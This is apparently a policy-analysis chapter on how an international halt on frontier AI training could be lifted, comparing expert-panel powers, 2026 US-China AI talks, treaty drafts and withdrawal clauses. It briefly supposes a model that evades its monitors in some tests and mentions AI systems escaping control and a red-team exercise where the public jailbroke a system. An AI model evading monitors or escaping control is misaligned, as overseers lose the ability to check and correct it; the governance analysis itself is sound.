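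BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes the part of the leaders' statement most relevant to a restart, which proposes that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Even governments that want a stronger body therefore envisage experts detecting when a threshold is crossed and governments then meeting. The wording does not rule out giving experts more power later, but the statement does not request it.

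Trump rejected such proposals in the Assembly as a "globalist scheme". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the White House was nearly alone in its position, which differed even from Xi Jinping's. Most governments would probably accept more international control than the United States would, but a halt depends on the United States, so their support matters less than one would expect from their number.

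American statements from 2026 are also an imperfect guide to how the United States would treat a restart. It would be in a halt only if its government had changed its mind about the danger or been replaced. The refusal to accept outside control may last longer, because presidents of both parties showed it in the WTO cases.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US National Security Council and State Department and China's foreign ministry led official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but trade officials took the lead in 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September talks within a round of economic and trade consultations, and Bessent led for the United States. At the summit that followed, the presidents agreed on the AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI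 safety* (2026) describes their agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces as a separate step. This separation suggests that at least one of the governments did not see AI incidents as a purely military problem.

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had defined which incidents would call for using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If engineers ran the channel, they could use it to compare test results, while military officers would probably limit it to emergencies.

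Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two countries would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese side had similar topics in mind. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed common grades of AI risk and a common definition of "major risk". The commentary also called for rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they do not. Regulators in many civil industries have rules of this kind.

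It is unclear whether the round that Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced for November took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked for a date, told reporters to ask the department in charge. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but five days later Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have held it in private or counted the exchanges in Shenzhen as the round.

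The Shenzhen meeting didn't bring Trump's and Xi's positions much closer. Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

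### If experts measure and security officials decide

Governments could divide the work, letting experts run the tests and monitor data centres while security officials decide whether to raise the threshold. On the evidence so far, this is the most likely outcome. The 20 leaders proposed something close to it, and the topics for the dialogue between Washington and Beijing are mostly definitions and testing. The United States has a similar division at home, where one part of the Commerce Department tests models and another runs export controls.

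Assessing a model's risk is hard to separate from deciding whether to allow a restart. Suppose experts find that a model evades its monitors in 2 tests out of 1,000. The model passes if governments have agreed to allow a restart at any rate below 1 in 100, but fails by a wide margin if the limit is 1 in 10,000. The experts' measurement is the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the limit in effect makes the decision. Security officials could even choose the limit after seeing the result.

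Officials could also cite evidence that the experts have not seen. A government that wanted to prolong the halt might point to intelligence about a rival's secret training, and one that wanted to end it might say that classified tests had gone well. Outsiders could not check either claim. Letting experts advise while officials decide would keep sovereignty costs low, since no panel could bind a government. But it would lose much of the benefit expected under trustee theory, because a rival would have to believe the officials as well as the experts.

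### Signs of which way governments are leaning

Some signs would be visible long before anyone negotiated a restart. The table lists six and gives the position in early December 2026.

| What to watch | Points towards security | Points towards technical control | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the talks between Washington and Beijing | Defence and intelligence officials | Science and standards agencies | Economic officials |
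| Who staffs the incident channel | Military officers | Engineers | Not announced |
| Which law governments use to restrict AI | Export-control or defence law | Product-safety law | Export controls in the US, product safety in the EU |
| What happens to test results | Governments keep them secret | Evaluators publish them | Some of each |
| What a new AI treaty provides on security | A self-judging exception | Review by a court or panel | The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national security and defence |
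| Which danger leaders name | A rival's lead | Loss of control over models | Mostly the rival in Washington, while Xi stresses human control |

The role of the economic officials in the first row is the hardest to interpret. Their governments may be treating AI as an industry, or the trade talks may have been the only working channel. If the dialogue moves to the defence ministries after an incident, the second explanation will look more likely.

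More evidence could come from the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again, and from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which Miliband has promised to centre on control of AI. A domestic order stopping a company from starting a large training run might reveal more. The law the government used and the ministry that signed the order would show how the government classifies training, and that ministry would probably expect to decide when the company may begin.

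## Whether the design of the body can lower the cost

Even if security officials expect to control a restart, the drafters of a halt must still decide what happens when an expert panel reports that training can safely resume. They can give the report no legal effect, let it lift the limit at once, or choose something in between. A government that refuses to let experts make the final decision may accept an arrangement that gives their report less legal effect.

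### Four grades of expert power

At the weakest grade of authority, the panel only advises, and governments may keep or lift the limit whatever it reports. A state gives up some secrecy to provide the panel with evidence, and may have to explain publicly why it disagrees. Sovereignty costs are low, and a panel biased towards the companies can do little harm. But an advisory panel does not make a government's promise to wait more credible, because a government that loses patience can ignore the advice.

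With a required finding, governments may lift the halt only after the panel finds that training is safe, and they still vote on whether to lift it. A state gives up the freedom to restart early, but it can still refuse a restart that would leave it behind. Its main worry would be agency loss, because a slow or over-cautious panel could prolong the halt for years.

If the United States and China can each veto a restart, each can stop the other without the panel. The required finding would then mainly protect everyone else, in case the two governments gave in to their companies and decided to restart together.

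A stronger panel makes a finding that takes effect after, say, 30 days unless governments block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this kind of default for challenge inspections, and under Resolution 2231 an inspectors' report was enough to lift sanctions without any vote. Governments can correct the panel before any harm occurs, which reduces agency loss, but only if they have enough votes.

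Suppose a council of 20 governments oversees the halt, and a great power that objects to a restart can count on six allies, so it has seven votes. If any one member can block the finding, the great power has a veto and gives up very little. If blocking takes a third of the council, or seven votes, it succeeds only if every ally votes with it. If blocking takes three quarters, or 15 votes, it cannot block the finding even with all six allies. The phrase "unless governments block it" can therefore describe almost anything from a national veto to a decision by experts.

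At the top of the scale, the panel makes the final decision. The limit rises when the panel reports, and states give up the power to refuse. This design answers none of the three objections to delegation, but it stops a government from prolonging the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, in the way the United States could prolong the ban on Iraqi exports. A country without a veto, such as India, might prefer this design to a decision by Washington and Beijing.

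| Power of the panel | What a state gives up | Reason for reluctance it answers best | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Some secrecy, and the ability to ignore experts quietly | Sovereignty costs | Promises to wait are no more credible |
| Required finding | The freedom to restart early | Rivalry, since no state faces a restart it opposes if each has a veto | The panel may delay |
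| Finding that governments can block | The ability to stop a restart by doing nothing | Agency loss | A great power may lack the votes |
| Final decision | The power to refuse a restart | None | All three objections |

### Experts who can tighten the limit but not loosen it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt overseen by two bodies. The Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and tests models. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years and can recall them, and either government can veto the body's decisions.

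The Director-General may change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations can help someone build a biological weapon. The Director-General could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ the same day, because another developer might otherwise train a similar model within the month. A proposal to raise the limit would rarely qualify as urgent, since a month's delay costs companies money and may hold up new medicines but seldom makes anyone less secure. A lasting increase needs the agreement of both governments, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules.

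However, the emergency power covers "changes", so it could also be used to raise the limit. A Director-General could argue that a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members, and that keeping the limit low had become the security risk. Thirty days would be more than enough for a week-long training run. Another safeguard in the draft would probably prevent this, because any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would still be safer if the Director-General could only lower the limit.

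The technical body also has less power to tighten the limit than it appears to. If either government withholds approval after 30 days, the limit returns to 10²⁴, which may allow more dangerous models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. Their draft bans much of the research behind this trend, but might not stop all of it. A government that wanted more capable models could then get them by vetoing each reduction, without proposing a restart.

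Scher and colleagues give the experts some power to let training go ahead. The Director-General can exempt activities such as medical AI and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ operations, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. If a government discovers an illegal run and halts it, the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. However, the experts can only propose a general restart.

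Other countries would have much less say than the two on the Council. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, and the others can only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Germany, for example, would let two foreign governments decide when training may restart, unless it won a seat on the Council. Its sovereignty costs would come mostly from the Council rather than the experts, and a required finding would reduce them.

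### Finke's five-year deadline

Finke proposes a halt that ends after five years. During that time, the parties set up a new organisation, which proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties have to agree to them, and the organisation then determines whether they have been met. Experts therefore only advise on what the conditions should be, but their judgement of whether they have been met may be close to final. The inspectors had a similar role under Resolution 2231, where governments chose the steps Iran had to take.

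Finke also grades possible conditions by how well they preserve sovereignty.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the halt | How well it preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|
| A state may leave after extraordinary events | High |
| The parties specify the conditions later | High |
| A fixed time limit | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, which could include approval by experts | Medium |
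| A joint global AI project exists | Low |
| The agreement contains no condition | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not evidence of what governments would accept. The high rating for specifying conditions later is also less meaningful than it looks, because governments would not yet have committed to anything. They could face a much higher sovereignty cost five years later, when they have to choose the conditions.

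Finke considers a council of experts whose approval would relax the limit, but doubts that governments would accept it. The council might worry mostly about human extinction while a government worried more about unemployment. It might also be more or less cautious than the governments as a group. In the principal-agent model, both are cases of a panel whose preferences differ from those of its principals. Governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

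Governments could reduce the council's discretion by asking it narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of AI safety problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that researchers would have to solve first. Governments would choose the problems, and experts would judge the solutions.

But a narrow test may measure the wrong thing. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A panel whose mandate covered only the first test would have had to approve the system. If its finding had taken effect after 30 days, governments would have learned of the failure in time to block the approval.

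Existing treaties offer few models for these conditions. Finke surveyed nine, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Montreal Protocol. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

The five-year deadline also changes what a government can achieve by refusing to agree. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the halt has no end date, so a government that refuses every change keeps it going. Under Finke's proposal, the parties may agree to a two-year extension if they cannot settle on conditions. If they cannot agree on that either, the halt presumably ends. A government that wants to restart could therefore reject every condition and wait while its companies stockpiled chips for a known date. Finke suggests that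 only some of the parties might need to agree to move to the next phase. That would help if a minor party held out, but the United States and China would both insist on being in the deciding group.

### A consensus that nobody declares

An October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans. According to Scher and colleagues, the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement is closest to a required finding, but it does not specify who would make the finding.

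If a treaty used the same words, governments would soon disagree about what they meant. Suppose 70 per cent of 2,000 AI researchers say in a survey that superintelligence would be safe. One government might call this a broad consensus, while another might point to the 600 who disagreed or ask how many of the others worked for companies that wanted to restart. A panel could settle the scientific question, but its members would have no special authority to say whether the public agreed.

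*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would give an international agency much more power. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and commits states to negotiate the agency's creation. Experts would come close to having the final decision, because the agency would adjust the limit, and the limit could be lifted if the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

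Three details in Miotti's draft would make that power harder to use. Member states would also review the limit every year, and the draft does not settle whose view prevails if they disagree with the agency. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they need, so the ban would remain even if the agency lifted the limit. The agency would also do its own research on powerful AI, so its staff would be judging their own work, and some might want to go further.

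*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a narrower approach, in which binding rules would cover only two dangers: that people might lose control of the most capable systems, and that someone might use them to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to systems that took roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and were also far more capable than earlier ones. Governments would keep full control over everything else, including industrial policy and rules on content. The paper models this approach on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when countries adopted common standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the whole system.

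Stauffacher argues that no country gives up much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Both are surely right about the outcome, but a dispute over a restart would be about whether a particular training run could lead to it, and governments might disagree about this even if they all wanted to survive.

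Under a narrow agreement, states give up control over fewer subjects, but the restart is still one of them. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold, but does not specify whether its conclusions would bind anyone. Governments would have to widen the panel's mandate before it could do more than summarise evidence.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving powers of this kind to a network of national AI safety institutes, which would set the threshold and revise it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its home state would have to pause development. The experts' decision would be nearly final on paper, but they would work for the governments they were judging. Scholefield and colleagues note that only an institute in the developer's own country may get the access and security clearance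 that some tests require. In that case, an American institute would clear American models, and China would have to trust its judgment. This reduces the sovereignty cost by giving up much of the credibility that a panel is supposed to provide.

The table shows who could raise the limit under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who could raise the limit | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Advice |
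| Finke | The parties choose the conditions, and an organisation judges whether they are met | Advice on the conditions, then close to a final decision |
| Superintelligence statement | Nobody named | Required finding |
| Stauffacher | Not settled, though the UN panel reviews the threshold | Advice, unless governments widen the panel's mandate |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes | Close to a final decision, but by governments' own experts |
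| Miotti | An international agency, with yearly reviews by states | Close to a final decision |

Drafters could also change who does the training. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving one international project a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The proposal is modelled mainly on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. If only this project could train above the limit, a restart would not put one country's companies ahead. That would address the fear of unequal gains more directly than any expert panel could.

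Finke's low rating for a joint project shows what governments would give up in return. The project might become more powerful than any single member, and states seldom want to create such a body. A country could also prolong the halt by staying out if its participation were required to end it.

### Whether a right to leave helps

A withdrawal clause limits what a state can lose by letting it end its own obligations without the others' consent, usually after a period of notice. If a government loses 5 units a month from an unnecessarily long halt, four months' notice caps its loss at 20 units and twelve months' at 60. Without a clause, the loss has no obvious limit. Finke expects governments to want to be able to leave an AI agreement in particular, because their view of the risks may change quickly, and thinks a state without a way out is more likely to cheat.

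But the other members know that the state may leave, so its promise is worth less to them. In the earlier example, a government valued a halt at 10 units if both sides kept it and at −30 if its rival broke it early. Suppose that, without a withdrawal clause, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the halt. The halt is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units. A clause might make the rival more likely to leave but give the government time to prepare, so that it values an early end at −10 units instead of −30. If the chance of the rival leaving rises to 40 per cent, the halt is again worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. The clause therefore helps the government that stays only if that chance remains below 40 per cent.

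Much therefore depends on whether the notice gives others enough time to respond. Finke recommends four months, the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that a member could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. That is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that an earlier study examined.

A four-month notice period may not protect members from each other. During a halt, American and Chinese data centres would still be running existing models. A state that left could use them, without building anything new, to complete a large training run about a week after its notice ended. The other members would have to prepare their own runs during the notice period, so one state's announcement that it was leaving could start a race.

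Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by setting strict conditions on withdrawal. A state must give twelve months' notice and justify its decision by citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. Before it leaves, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may act against it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these actions as narrow, targeted cyber and military operations, for use when other methods fail.

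These terms make the promise much stronger, but they remove most of the protection a withdrawal clause normally gives. A government that thought the halt had gone on too long could leave legally and still be unable to train a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. It is also hard to see who could make a nuclear power surrender its chips after it had decided to leave.

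States have used withdrawal or termination clauses in four of the nine treaties that Finke surveyed. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Many governments do not accept that North Korea's withdrawal was valid, so even a clear right to leave may not prevent a dispute. Nine treaties are too few to show whether these clauses encourage states to leave, but China would probably notice that the United States accounts for two of the four cases.

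Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave for roughly its first 14 years, worked fairly well. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree, and it sometimes lets one party withdraw because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider had the chance to build more advanced AI than the members.

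### One restart under each grade

Suppose that on 1 March the panel finds, by 12 votes to 3, that the limit can safely rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. The American government agrees. China objects, because American companies have more chips and would gain more. One of those companies has 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips ready and, at the rate assumed earlier, could complete a run at the new limit in about a week. Under the agreement, the council of 20 governments described above can lift the limit only by consensus, and China has seven votes there, including its own.

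If the panel can only advise, its finding does not change the limit. The United States can publicise the finding to put pressure on China, or offer China access to chips in return for its consent. If neither works, the United States can give notice. With a four-month notice period, the company could start on 1 July.

Requiring a finding from the panel leads to the same result here. The panel's finding allows a vote, but China votes against lifting the limit. The limit stays at 10²⁴, so the American company gains nothing from the panel's extra power.

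If both governments wanted to restart and the panel refused to approve it, they could ignore the refusal if it were only advice, but a required finding would stop them until they changed the agreement. If the two could amend the agreement alone, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could remove the requirement the same day. A required finding therefore restrains the great powers only if other states must also consent to its removal.

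If the finding takes effect after 30 days unless governments block it, the limit is due to rise on 31 March. If a single member can block it, China does so and the limit stays, but China has to object openly before the deadline. If blocking takes 15 votes, China fails to block it, and the American company starts its run on 31 March and finishes around 7 April. Even if China gave notice of withdrawal on the day of the finding, a four-month notice period would keep it in the agreement until 1 July, nearly three months after the run ended.

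If the panel makes the final decision, the company can start its run on 1 March and finish around 8 March. China has no legal way to stop the run, but China could start its own or stop cooperating with inspectors. It might also refuse to recognise the panel's decision, as it did with the return of sanctions on Iran. The halt could collapse within days of the ruling, even though everyone had promised to respect it.

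| Power of the panel | Panel approves, China objects | Panel refuses, both governments want to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Limit stays | Limit can rise |
| Required finding | Limit stays | Limit stays unless states amend the agreement |
| Finding that any one member can block | Limit stays if China acts in time | Limit stays unless states amend the agreement |
| Finding that only 15 of 20 members can block | Limit rises after 30 days | Limit stays unless states amend the agreement |
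| Final decision | Limit rises at once | Limit stays unless states amend the agreement |

The results would be the same if the United States objected and China wanted to restart, as long as the United States also had too few votes to block the finding. When they sign, neither government can know which side it will be on.
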